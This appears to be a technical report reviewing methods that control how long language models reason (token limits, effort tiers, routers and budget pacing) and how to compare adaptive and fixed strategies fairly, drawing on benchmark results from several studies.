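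With GPT-4o-mini on six sets of mathematics questions, TALE cut the average response from 461 to 149 tokens, and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. A random mixture of direct answers and full solutions averaging 149 tokens would score about 62%. Accuracy with TALE rose by three points on GSM8K but fell from 78% to 70% on college-level questions. On those questions, TALE cut the responses of o3-mini, a reasoning model, from 1,164 to 678 tokens, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

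Response length only loosely follows the token limit stated in the prompt. In one example, GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens on a word problem with no limit, 86 when asked for fewer than 50, and 157 when asked for fewer than 10. Han and colleagues call this effect token elasticity. When the limit is too small to be feasible, the model doesn't follow it and goes back to a longer solution, so repeatedly lowering the limit can raise the operator's costs.

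TALE is also difficulty-aware rather than budget-aware, despite its name. It estimates the token limit in the prompt from the question alone, so the limit stays the same when the operator has fewer tokens available. An operator could scale all the estimates down to fit a budget, but only until the limits become so small that the model overshoots them, an effect called token elasticity.

Some reasoning models barely respond to a stated token limit. In *AdaCtrl*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told the small reasoning model S1.1-7B to limit its answer to 500 tokens. Its average length fell from 1,838 to 1,609 tokens on GSM8K and from 19,023 to 18,026 on AIME 2024. A limit of 1,000 tokens had much the same effect. This is one small model, and larger ones may follow such instructions better. Still, anyone planning to rely on a running countdown of remaining tokens, like the one Anthropic offers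 for agents, should first check that the model can follow a single fixed limit.

The second approach forces the model to stop or to continue reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) end a trace at the limit and have the model answer from what it has written, much as split-budget generation does. To make a trace longer, they replace the marker that ends reasoning with the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to write it. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry", their model counted two and was about to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it reread the question and counted three.

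Forced stopping can't exceed its limit, so it scores 100% on the paper's measure of control, the share of test settings in which the reasoning stays within preset bounds. Forced continuation raised the paper's 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a gain of two problems out of 30, and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500. The improvement flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often can send the model into a repetitive loop.

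Stopping early lowers accuracy, as the earlier tests with forced answers showed. This is partly because the model isn't given the limit in advance, so it can't plan a shorter solution.

A third approach trains the model to plan for a stated length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) put a target length in each prompt and used reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and keeping to the target. They report that this controls length better than the s1 method and that accuracy falls gradually as the target shrinks. At equal reasoning lengths, their 1.5-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o.

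The training targets probably limit which requests the model can follow. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), L1 was trained with targets drawn at random from 100 to 4,000 tokens, so a request for 10,000 would be outside its training range. HyperCLOVA's developers reused L1's rewards with five targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. They trained their model for about 300 steps to match the target, then for about 100 to treat it as a maximum and finish sooner where possible.

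The fourth approach uses a few trained tiers instead of numbers. In *SABER*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assigned each training question to a tier based on how many reasoning tokens the original model used on it. They then trained the model to follow the tier named in its system prompt, and added examples with no reasoning. The trained model has four modes, called NoThink, FastThink, CoreThink and DeepThink. On MATH, FastThink's traces were 65.4% shorter than the original model's, with accuracy 3.6% higher. An earlier version of the paper, *SABER* (2025), reports that FastThink used 79% fewer reasoning tokens than DeepThink with a 7-billion-parameter model.

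In AdaCtrl, a tag at the start of the response, "[Easy]" or "[Hard]", selects one of two reasoning tiers. Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 solved problems, half with short solutions and half with long ones. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote 16 responses to each problem. It earned a reward for using the right tag, which was "[Easy]" if more than 62.5% of those responses were correct. Shorter responses earned a bonus only if they were tagged "[Easy]". Users can set the tag themselves or let the model choose it.

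| AdaCtrl-7B | "[Easy]" imposed | "[Hard]" imposed | Model's own tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8%, 314 tokens | 92.6%, 2,058 | 91.0%, 349 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8%, 653 | 71.2%, 5,960 | 74.0%, 3,196 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.6%, 1,652 | 21.7%, 17,563 | 21.3%, 16,890 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0%, 896 | 22.1%, 16,115 | 19.2%, 15,749 |

A tag sets how the model reasons, but not for how long. "[Hard]" produced more than eight times as many tokens on AIME 2024 as on GSM8K. The model's own tags beat a random mixture of the two tiers by three points on MATH-500, but its choice of tag does not depend on the budget. It tagged 98.75% of its AIME 2024 responses as hard, so an operator with 2,000 tokens per problem would have to impose "[Easy]" and accept the lower score.

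### Pacing a budget over a stream of questions

The price rule assumes the operator can set the price from a sample of typical questions. When a fixed pool of tokens must last through a stream of questions, the price has to change along the way, because nobody knows how demanding the remaining questions will be.

If each question gets an equal share of the remaining tokens, easy questions don't use all of theirs and hard ones can't go over, so some of the budget is left unused at the end. Letting early questions use as many tokens as they need risks leaving too few for later ones.

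Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, steer between the two by updating a price after every response. Their system chooses between models, not between modes of one model, and its budget is in dollars, but the accounting would be the same. It knows the number of tasks in advance but not their content. Each task allows up to four attempts, and service stops as soon as total spending reaches the budget. For each available model, the router computes

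$$\text{score} = \hat p - \lambda\,\frac{\hat c}{b},$$

where $\hat p$ is an optimistic estimate of the chance of solving the task, $\hat c$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost, and $b$ is the amount set aside for the task. It calls the model with the highest score. If the call then costs $c$ and its allowance was $a$, the price changes to

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\exp\!\left[\eta\left(\frac{c}{a} - 1\right)\right],$$

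where $\eta$ sets how fast the price reacts. (The system also limits the size of each change.) In tokens, suppose 20,000 remain for ten questions with one attempt each, so the allowance is 2,000, and $\eta$ is 0.1. A response of 4,000 tokens raises the price by 10.5%, and a response of 1,000 lowers it by 4.9%. A second, slower adjustment raises $b$ above the equal share when recent calls have been cheap, and lowers it when they have been expensive.

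The router is designed to overestimate how many tokens a response will use, because one very long response can use up the budget for every later task. It divides possible lengths into a few intervals and picks the lowest boundary that the response is unlikely to exceed, rather than predicting an exact length. Four intervals worked better than 16 or 32 in tests.

Qin and colleagues give an example in which average budget use is a poor guide to choosing a model. The budget is 7.5 units. A risky model always solves the task and uses 1 unit with 80% probability, but 9 units otherwise. A predictable model solves it 75% of the time and always uses 4 units. The risky model has a higher success rate and lower average use (2.6 units), and it is the right first choice with one or two tasks left. With three tasks left, starting with the predictable model is better, by 2.55 expected solutions to 2.44,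 because a 9-unit call would end service before the remaining tasks. Calculating the longer cases shows that the predictable model remains the better first choice for up to six tasks. From seven on, the risky model is better again, because a 4-unit call takes the place of too many 1-unit calls. A long reasoning mode that occasionally falls into a loop carries the same kind of risk.

In live tests with five models, the router led by much more at tight budgets than at loose ones. With 2.5 cents for 400 MATH-500 problems, it solved 216 on average, compared with 101 for the best rival. With the same budget on GPQA, it solved 85, compared with 30. At the largest budgets tested, it led the best budget-aware rival by only 2.6 tasks on MATH-500 and 4.6 on GPQA. On the public benchmark RouterBench, it came first at ten of 14 budgets, including the eight tightest.

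The router also used more of its budget, averaging 93.4% over the MATH-500 tests, compared with 75.7% to 81.5% for the three competing budget-aware methods. With 30 cents for GPQA, the router spent nearly all of it and solved 242 questions, while one competing method solved 235 and left about 4 cents unspent.

Pacing explains only part of the lead. When Qin and colleagues froze the slower adjustment at a budget of 5 cents, the router solved 5 fewer MATH-500 problems and 13 fewer GPQA questions. When they removed the rule for abandoning a task after a failed attempt, it solved 99 and 67 fewer, respectively. Even the full system spent 54% of its largest GPQA budget on tasks it never solved. The size of the lead may not carry over to a choice between two modes of the same model, since different models can differ much more in price and ability.

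### Setting the effort of each turn in an agent

An agent makes many model calls in one task, so a router can choose a different effort level for each turn. *Measure Then Revise* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could write such a router as ordinary code. The agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high effort levels. It worked as a customer-service representative for a simulated online shop, on tasks from τ-bench that require talking to a customer and making the right changes to a database.

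The router is a Python program of at most 150 lines. Before each turn, it reads the recent conversation and sets the effort. If a low- or medium-effort turn proposes a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the router can have the agent redo that turn once at a higher level. Both versions count towards the budget. The budget is an average of twice the output tokens the agent uses when it runs at low effort throughout.

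In each run of the search, a second model wrote 12 candidate routers over four rounds, building on the best one so far. Sah and colleagues chose among the candidates using 50 tasks and measured the gains on 65 others. The search worked much better for setting effort than for rewriting the agent's instructions or adding checks before database changes, which altered accuracy on new tasks by between −3.0 and +0.2 points. Of 180 routers that five different models wrote, 172 beat constant low effort.

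However, 109 of the 180 routers (60.6%) exceeded the budget, even though the search had already replaced many drafts that used too many tokens. Only 22 of 144 first drafts from four of the models stayed within the budget on the search tasks. A router's code alone doesn't show how many tokens it will use, because that depends on how often each rule applies in real conversations.

The remedy is to measure the cost and send it back to the model that wrote the router:

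1. Run the draft on one conversation for each of the 50 search tasks. If mean tokens exceed the budget, go straight to revision.
2. Otherwise, run two more conversations per task. If the mean is above 95% of the budget, revise.
3. Give the model its own code, the turns and tokens used at each effort level, and the number of turns redone. Ask for a version that uses 85% of the budget and keeps the original idea.
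4. Repeat for up to three revisions.

With GLM-5.3 writing the routers, Sah and colleagues ran the search six times with this method and six times with the older one, which discards an over-budget draft and asks for another. On the search tasks, 38 of 72 routers had violations with the older method and 2 of 72 with the new one. Including conversations on new tasks, violations fell from 43 to 4. The new method also used fewer conversations on over-budget drafts, 6,300 compared with 13,500.

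Revision mostly removed high-effort turns, which used about 673 tokens each, compared with 255 for medium-effort turns. In the first three runs, they fell from 2.7 to 0.8 per conversation, while medium-effort turns stayed at about 6.7. One draft had used 2.76 times as many tokens as constant low effort. Its revised version kept high effort only for customers who asked for three or more things at once, and used medium effort when redoing a database change. This version used 1.74 times as many tokens as low effort and gained 12.3 points.

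The table shows each method's gain over constant low effort on the 65 new tasks, with the standard deviation between runs. The last four rows are learned methods that Sah and colleagues rebuilt for this setting.

| Method | Gain (points) | Tokens relative to low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort on every turn | 9.1 ± 2.1 | 1.64 |
| Written router, expensive drafts discarded | 5.4 ± 6.4 | 1.89 |
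| Written router, expensive drafts revised | 11.6 ± 2.9 | 1.79 |
| Confidence threshold | 2.6 ± 2.1 | 1.31 |
| Confidence threshold, retuned after the first results | 6.3 ± 3.8 | 1.81 |
| Predictor of success and cost | 6.5 ± 1.2 | 1.83 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 6.8 ± 4.7 | 1.37 |

All six runs with revision found a router that helped, and the best gained 15.9 points. But medium effort on every turn also fits the budget, and it needs no router and no search. The revised routers reached 49.7% accuracy and constant medium effort 48.2%, a difference that is not statistically significant, and the routers used about 9% more tokens. (The gap between the two gains looks larger, at 2.5 points, partly because the low-effort baseline happened to score about a point lower in the router runs.)

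A further test suggests that the routers helped mainly by raising the agent to medium effort. When the search started from constant medium effort instead of low, the routers it selected were 1.2 points worse than that starting point under the same absolute budget and 5.0 points worse under a looser one. If choosing the effort turn by turn added much, the search should have found some improvement over constant medium effort.

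The result depends on the size of the budget. A cap of 1.3 times the low-effort tokens would rule out constant medium effort, so a router would only have to beat a random mixture of low and medium. Sah and colleagues' simplest router gives little reason to expect that it would. It set the effort for a whole conversation from the customer's first message and gained 5.5 points at 1.40 times the tokens, almost exactly what the random mixture would gain. There was room to do better, since picking the tasks with hindsight gained 12.5 points at 1.23 times the tokens, although that gain includes lucky runs.

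None of the three learned methods did better than constant medium effort. The confidence threshold redid a low-effort turn at medium effort when the model had given its own words a low probability. At its original setting, it gained less than randomly mixing low and medium effort would have with the same number of tokens. The second method used ModernBERT, trained on 2,400 conversations, to predict success and token use. Its predictions of success scored only 0.58 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. One of its three runs used 1.74 times as many tokens as low effort on the search tasks but 2.04 times as many on the new tasks, which exceeded the cap.

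The reinforcement learning policy had an explicit token constraint, and its three runs gave different results. The first used medium effort on about 96% of turns and gained 11.8 points. In the second, training never improved on the starting policy. The third used low effort on almost every turn, so its gain of 2.6 points is probably noise. The first and third runs had each settled on nearly a single effort level, a form of mode collapse. These policies are rebuilt versions trained on little data, so the originals may do better.

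The feedback fits each written router to a particular cap, but the code isn't given the number of tokens remaining. It would make the same choices with half the budget, so the operator would have to repeat the revision for the new cap.

### A router trained to find the least effort for each step

In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to set the reasoning effort for each step an agent takes. This router, a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, reads the agent's history, writes a short rationale and picks low, medium or high effort for GPT-OSS-20B. To get training labels, they took successful runs and reran each step three times at every effort level. They labeled each step with the lowest level that reproduced the original action all three times.

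These labels rest on the assumption that earlier steps went well, so Yang and colleagues added reinforcement learning on whole tasks for τ-bench. Each step carries a penalty of 0.2 points for low effort, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high, and a successful task earns 5 points minus the average penalty of its steps. A success earns 4.8 points at constant low effort and 4.0 at constant high effort, so high effort earns a higher average reward only if it succeeds more than 1.2 times as often. The penalties are set during training, so this threshold stays the same whatever budget the operator later has.

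The table shows accuracy and mean reasoning tokens per task. The τ-bench rows use the router after reinforcement learning. The last column is for a baseline that runs each task at either constant medium or constant high effort, chosen at random, and uses the same number of tokens as ARES.

| Tasks | Low | Medium | High | Random effort per step | ARES | Mixture, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
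| τ-bench, retail | 35.0% (223) | 47.3% (1,198) | 54.8% (8,756) | 43.5% (3,126) | 58.5% (4,141) | 50.2% |
| τ-bench, airline | 32.0% (250) | 42.0% (1,961) | 38.0% (17,472) | 34.0% (10,437) | 42.0% (2,653) | 41.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 8.0% (332) | 34.0% (3,590) | 42.7% (12,276) | 30.7% (2,616) | 41.3% (6,781) | 37.2% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 37.4% (520) | 42.6% (4,170) | 45.0% (21,424) | 40.3% (6,643) | 46.5% (11,723) | 43.7% |

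The retail result is the strongest evidence here for choosing effort step by step. ARES used 53% fewer tokens than constant high effort and scored 3.7 points higher, and it beat the mixture by about eight points. ARES led the mixture by less on the research tasks (about six of 150) and the browsing tasks (about four of 129).

On the airline tasks, constant medium effort matched ARES with 26% fewer tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the router did much worse, with 36.0% accuracy and 13,577 tokens, because it chose high effort on more than half the steps even though high effort was less accurate than medium. On these tasks, reinforcement learning mostly taught the router to choose high effort less often, cutting its share of steps to under 20%.

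The two agent studies disagree about whether higher effort helps GPT-OSS-20B. Yang and colleagues found that high effort raised its score on retail tasks by almost 20 points, while Sah and colleagues found no significant gain from raising its effort. The studies used different models to play the customer, which may partly explain the difference. An operator should check that higher effort helps in their own setting before building a router to choose the effort level.

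Yang and colleagues also used the retail router, without retraining, to choose effort levels for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. With the router, the model scored 65.2% using 3,729 tokens, compared with 62.0% using 972 at constant medium effort and 67.8% using 4,856 at constant high effort. A random mixture of medium and high effort using the same number of tokens as the router would score about 66.1%, though Yang and colleagues describe the router's result as strong generalisation.

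## Comparing adaptive with fixed strategies

An adaptive method can beat a fixed one by choosing well how long to reason on each question. It can also win because the fixed strategy was badly set up, used fewer tokens, or had a worse prompt or less training. Winning for those reasons does not justify choosing the reasoning length separately for each question.

### What a fair comparison needs

A study of an adaptive strategy should compare it with each mode used alone, including the middle effort levels. If the only baseline is long reasoning on every question, any saving looks like a success, even when a fixed setting with less reasoning would have saved as much. For example, constant medium effort did about as well as Sah and colleagues' written routers, and Nie and colleagues' cascade did worse than the short mode once that mode was allowed 512 tokens. *More* (2026) uses the right baselines,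 comparing a 7-billion-parameter coding model that picks its own response format with the same model held to each of four formats. The adaptive version had the highest average score on code and used 52.8% fewer tokens than constant long reasoning.

The comparison should also include random mixtures of modes, because a method whose accuracy and token use both fall between those of two modes may do no better than choosing between them at random. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), which studies models that judge other models' answers, compares its router with random routing at each budget. It also tests asking the model whether to reason. The model's answer was almost always yes, so this was the same as having no router.

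A comparison of adaptive and fixed strategies should match the tokens they actually use, not a nominal limit that one of them may not reach. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, showed how much this can matter. They allowed each method up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. At equal budgets, a majority vote over several solutions beat both multi-agent debate and Reflexion (in which a model critiques its attempt and retries) on four of five datasets, and was competitive on the fifth. Debate looked worst when they counted tokens, because each agent has to reread what the others wrote. However, Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method, won by a wide margin at an equal budget with GPT-4 on a number puzzle.

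Routers, drafts and trial answers also use tokens, which must be included in the adaptive strategy's total. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) counts both the signal that triggers a switch and the reasoning that follows. With both counted, GPT-5.1 used more tokens on one of the paper's benchmarks when it switched between methods than when it always used the more token-intensive one.

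Training also improves each mode, so the comparison needs a control for it, such as the single-mode models that Kassenaar and colleagues trained. Both strategies should also use the same prompts and scoring rules. *RouteAudit* (2026) examined routers that decide which verifiers to run, and found that using different rules to combine the verifiers' verdicts for the router and the baseline can distort the comparison. At the paper's main price setting, the routers only matched the best fixed choices.

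Thresholds and other settings should be chosen on data outside the test set. Suppose ten versions of a router are equally accurate and each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 3 points above its true accuracy on average. The bias is smaller when the versions are one router with different thresholds, because their choices overlap. Choosing settings on the test set is common enough that *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ten routers, flags some scores as the highest reached on the test set.

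Finally, a study should repeat its runs. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on the same 294 questions, with the random seed fixed and sampling turned off. Of the 4,116 scores, 221 (5.37%) flipped between right and wrong, and the total cost fell by 3.8%. Coding questions accounted for 73 of the flips and mathematics for one. Most flips cancelled out, but one of the leading models went from 249 correct answers to 252. The "best single model", the usual baseline for routers, also varied with the scoring method, as five different models came first under ten reasonable ways of scoring.

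### The random-mixture line

Let the short mode have accuracy $a_S$ and use $c_S$ tokens on average, and let $a_L$ and $c_L$ be the same quantities for the long mode. A random mixture that averages $T$ tokens sends a share

$$s = \frac{T - c_S}{c_L - c_S}$$

of questions to the long mode and has an expected accuracy of $a_S + s\,(a_L - a_S)$, which traces the line between the two modes.

In *RouterBench*, Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to routers that choose between models. With more than two options, the best mixtures follow the upper edge of all the lines between them, and this edge stays flat wherever spending more doesn't improve accuracy. They call a router that mixes along this edge the Zero router and consider another router significant only if it does better.

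Leaving medium effort out of the fixed baselines can greatly overstate the advantage of an adaptive strategy. In the ARES study's retail tests of GPT-OSS-20B, constant medium effort averaged 1,198 reasoning tokens and scored 47.3%. A mixture of low and high effort with the same average would score about 37%. If the comparison included only that mixture, a router could be credited with about 10 points that medium effort alone provides.

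RouterBench covers 11 models on eight datasets. Hu and colleagues tested two learned routers, one that looked up similar training questions and one based on a small neural network. Neither significantly beat the Zero router overall, even though the published results use the best hyperparameters. The learned routers beat it on two datasets, matched it on two and did worse on two.

A simulated cascade, which tried models from cheapest to most expensive until a judge accepted an answer, did better. It clearly beat the Zero router when the judge was wrong no more than 10% of the time, but its performance could fall quickly when the judge's error rate was above 20%. The learned routers also came out ahead on 800 real queries from a search company, where they used words such as "2024" to identify queries to send to models with web access. That is an easier problem than choosing a mode, since only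 some of the models could look up recent facts.

### Telling questions apart, or only datasets

A score above the line doesn't prove that a router can tell individual questions apart. Suppose a test combines 100 easy questions, on which the short mode scores 95% and the long mode 96%, with 100 hard ones, on which they score 30% and 70%. A router that sends all the hard questions to the long mode and all the easy ones to the short mode scores 82.5%. Random choice with the same share of long responses scores about 72.8%. The router could gain this lead of almost 10 points just by detecting which set each question came from.

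Let $z$ be 1 when the router picks the long mode and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be the gain from reasoning. The router's lead over a random mixture with the same share of long responses is the covariance of $z$ and $g$, which splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(z, g) = \mathbb{E}_d\big[\text{Cov}(z, g \mid d)\big] + \text{Cov}_d\big(\bar z_d,\ \bar g_d\big).$$

Here $d$ is the dataset, and $\bar z_d$ and $\bar g_d$ are averages within it. The first term is the benefit of choosing between questions in the same dataset, and the second is the benefit of using the long mode more on datasets where it helps more.

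Shuffling a router's choices can separate what it gains by picking questions within a dataset from what it gains by using long reasoning more in some datasets than others. The test needs results for both modes on every question. It randomly reassigns the router's long choices within each dataset, perhaps 1,000 times, keeping the number per dataset the same. The router's real score minus the average shuffled score estimates the gain from picking questions within datasets. If the real score isn't higher than nearly all the shuffled scores, there is no evidence that the router distinguishes questions within a dataset. Token use needs the same check, because the questions the router picks may have longer traces than those picked at random.

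A gain from recognising datasets is still useful if an operator's traffic is mixed. But the operator would get the same gain from a table that assigns one mode to each kind of task, without a router.

Evidence from routers that choose between models suggests that much of their benefit is of this simple kind. Li and colleagues compared ten routers over 21 datasets and 33 models. Several, including the commercial OpenRouter, did not reliably beat the best single model, and the leading ones scored close to a rule that gives each dataset its best model. Two of the leading routers were correct less than a quarter of the time on questions that at most three of the 20 smaller models got right. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports the same pattern in more routers, finding that they learn which models are strong in general but have trouble identifying which one will solve a particular hard question.

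In Lee's data, a router could have improved on the best single model on 29 of the 294 questions, which that model failed in at least one run and another model got right in both. A table assigning one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29. Splitting the table by language recovered two more, leaving six for a more sophisticated router. Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so it would probably recover a smaller share on new ones.

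### HRBench

HRBench, from May 2026, is the broadest comparison of methods for choosing a reasoning mode. Ning and colleagues ran 527 experiments on six models with 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, using problems from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. The methods fall into three families.

- In prompt-based selection, a system prompt tells the model to judge each problem's difficulty and to reason briefly or at length accordingly.
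- In routing, the model rates the problem in a separate call of at most 256 tokens, then answers in the mode that the rating implies.
- In escalation, which they call "speculative", the model starts again in the long mode if its short answer contains one of 55 listed expressions, such as "wait" or "not certain", or if its token probabilities were too spread out. Both passes count towards the total.

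Ning and colleagues conclude that no family of methods is best everywhere. Prompt-based selection was the most accurate of the three on Qwen3.5-9B, Seed-OSS-36B and Kimi-K2.5, while escalation was the most accurate on gpt-oss-20B and DeepSeek-V3.1. On Qwen3.5-9B, prompt-based selection did best in mathematics and science, and escalation did best in programming.

HRBench also trained Qwen3.5-9B for each family, using supervised examples, preference pairs or GRPO. Average accuracy changed by at most about a point, while token use fell by 12% to 65%. The 65% reduction came from a router trained with GRPO. Oddly, this router averaged 7,100 tokens on AIME, fewer than either the short mode (12,800) or the long mode (23,100), even though training changed only the router. The likeliest explanation is that it often chose another option, a trace limited to between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. HRBench has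 no baseline that always uses that option.

HRBench doesn't compare its methods with a random mixture either. The table gives mean accuracy, mean tokens in brackets, and the lead in points over the best fixed strategy with the same number of tokens. That strategy is a random mixture when the long mode is more accurate, and a single mode otherwise. Ning and colleagues don't report these leads, which were calculated for this report from HRBench's averages, unrounded where possible.

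| Model | Short mode | Long mode | Router | Prompt-based selection | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18.7% (14,000) | 11.8% (26,600) | 14.0% (24,700), −4.7 | 13.2% (29,200), −5.5 | 14.1% (35,300), −4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.4% (5,500) | 50.9% (16,400) | 54.0% (14,300), +1.7 | 57.6% (12,400), +5.2 | 55.8% (21,200), +3.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% (800) | 36.4% (19,700) | 29.2% (9,100), −0.5 | 32.9% (4,000), +6.4 | 36.8% (20,400), +0.4 |
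| Seed-OSS-36B | 27.0% (915) | 51.5% (13,500) | 39.2% (7,400), −0.4 | 46.3% (8,200), +5.1 | 43.9% (10,000), −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% (1,700) | 67.4% (3,200) | 68.9% (2,700), +2.7 | 74.7% (3,300), +7.3 | 75.8% (4,200), +8.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.3% (2,400) | 73.9% (8,900) | 77.8% (7,400), +4.3 | 80.8% (7,400), +7.3 | 74.5% (10,300), +0.6 |

(HRBench prints 42.4% for the short mode and 47.6% for prompt-based selection on Qwen3.5-9B, but their five scores average 52.4% and 57.6%. Every average it prints for this model is 10 points too low, so the gaps between methods hold. It gives no separate benchmark scores for the other models.)

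On gpt-oss-20B, the router scored 29.2%, while a random mixture using the same 9,100 tokens would score about 29.7%. On Seed-OSS-36B, the router scored about 39.2%, and the random mixture would score about 39.6%. Asking these models to rate difficulty seems to have worked no better than choosing modes at random with the same token use. On Qwen3.5-2B, always using the short mode scored higher than every other method and used the fewest tokens.

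The router did better on the largest models. On Kimi-K2.5 it beat both fixed modes, which choosing between them at random can't do on average. Unless the result was due to luck or an effect of the prompt, the router must have sent at least some problems to the mode that suited them, though it may have done so only by distinguishing code from mathematics.

These figures have no error bars. For Qwen3.5-9B, the standard error of one five-benchmark average is roughly 2 points, assuming the problems are a random sample of similar ones. The differences of −0.5 and −0.4 points could therefore reflect a small real benefit or a small real loss, and those of +1.7 and +2.7 aren't clear wins. The 5- to 7-point leads of prompt-based selection are less likely to be due to chance.

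These gains may have little to do with choosing a mode. The prompt allows brief reasoning on problems of medium difficulty, so the model isn't restricted to the two modes that define the line. Ning and colleagues list medium effort among their baselines but report no results for it. On gpt-oss-20B, medium effort could well account for the whole 6.4-point lead, since it was far above the line in the ARES study.

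The prompt for selecting a mode also describes the model as an expert problem solver, which the fixed modes' prompts don't. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3.5-9B scored 53.0% with 3,100 tokens in the plain short mode, and 69.7% with 3,200 tokens in the same mode with an added instruction to write its reasoning as a compact sketch. If a change of wording can add about 17 points at nearly the same length, a fair test of prompt-based selection has to give the fixed modes an equally good prompt.

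### Why the short mode wins on Qwen3.5-9B

On average, Qwen3.5-9B was more accurate in the short mode than in the long mode and used a third as many tokens. The scores on the individual benchmarks show where the difference in accuracy comes from. The last two columns of the table give the number of problems solved, calculated from the percentages, and the mean tokens across the five benchmarks.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Solved, of 1,261 | Tokens |
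|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mode | 86.8% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 35.9% | 32.8% | 735 | 5,500 |
| Long mode | 85.0% | 70.0% | 54.5% | 21.6% | 23.5% | 676 | 16,400 |
| Same stated limit for every problem | 87.8% | 73.3% | 65.2% | 45.5% | 35.0% | 794 | 12,400 |
| Prompt-based selection | 85.4% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 734 | 12,400 |
| Router | 85.8% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 29.9% | 29.2% | 711 | 14,300 |
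| Escalation | 84.8% | 63.3% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 32.2% | 743 | 21,200 |

The long mode scores lower than the short mode on the two programming sets. Without them, it would lead by about five points on average. Reasoning probably doesn't make this model worse at programming, because other methods that reason scored far higher on LiveCodeBench. One of them, an implementation of s1 with a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, scored 43.7%, twice the long mode's 21.6%, while using about the same number of tokens on average.

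A more likely cause is that many long traces were cut off before they produced a program, since HRBench limits every response to 32,768 tokens. The long mode's mean of 16,100 tokens on LiveCodeBench would result if a third of responses hit that cap and the rest averaged about 7,800. That split is a guess, because HRBench doesn't report how many responses it cut off. The comparison with s1 also doesn't isolate the effect of stopping traces. On MATH-500, s1 used 16,300 tokens to the long mode's 9,100, so it lengthened many traces too.

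Ning and colleagues may have made things worse by always choosing the most likely next token, which can get a model stuck in a repetitive loop. The model card for Qwen3.5-9B, as copied in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B*, recommends sampling at a temperature of 1.0 when reasoning is on.

Truncation can distort a comparison. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), output limits cut off 65% of responses on one benchmark and 57% on another, which made many questions look unsolvable. The paper recommends limits that cut off fewer than 5% of responses. A study of reasoning modes should report the truncation rate for each mode separately.

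Even the short mode averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME, so the model clearly worked through those problems in its answer.

The third row of the table is the most damaging for adaptive choice. That method states the same 512-token limit for every problem, which the model overshoots by a long way. It is a fixed strategy, and it solved 60 more problems than prompt-based selection with the same mean tokens. Even a crude table beats the router: using the long mode on AIME and the short mode everywhere else would score 55.7% on average with 7,500 tokens, compared with the router's 54.0% and 14,300. (This picks the modes with hindsight, though only the AIME choice adds to its score.)

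### Small test sets

Prompt-based selection averages 5.2 points higher than the short mode on HRBench, although it solved one fewer problem (734 to 735). The whole lead comes from AIME, where prompt-based selection solved 24 of 30 problems and the short mode solved 16. HRBench weights its five benchmarks equally, so each AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points and each MATH-500 problem moves it by 0.04. AIME also accounts for about 70% of the variance behind the 2-point standard error.

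Equal weighting can be reasonable. An operator who cares about competition mathematics as much as everything else combined might want to give AIME even more weight, but the test would then need more than 30 competition problems.

When two methods answer the same $n$ questions and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly

$$\sqrt{d/n}.$$

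If an adaptive and a fixed strategy differ in correctness on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 5.8 points on AIME, with 30 questions, and 1.4 points on MATH-500, with 500. A lead needs to be about twice the standard error to be convincing, which is nearly 12 points on AIME and 3 on MATH-500. Running AIME many times averages out random variation in the model's responses, but it doesn't show how a strategy would do on 30 other problems.

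### Oracles that take credit for luck

Many papers judge a router by how close its accuracy comes to an oracle's, but chance can inflate the oracle's score. Suppose each of two modes has an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly. No router can be expected to exceed 50%, because neither mode is ever the better choice. But if the oracle's score is computed by running each mode once and counting a question as solved when either response is right, it will be about 75%, because both modes fail on only about a quarter of questions.

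Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the general case. If mode $m$ succeeds on a question with probability $p_m$, the most that a router can achieve there is $\max_m p_m$. With independent responses, the chance that at least one mode is right is

$$1 - \prod_m (1 - p_m).$$

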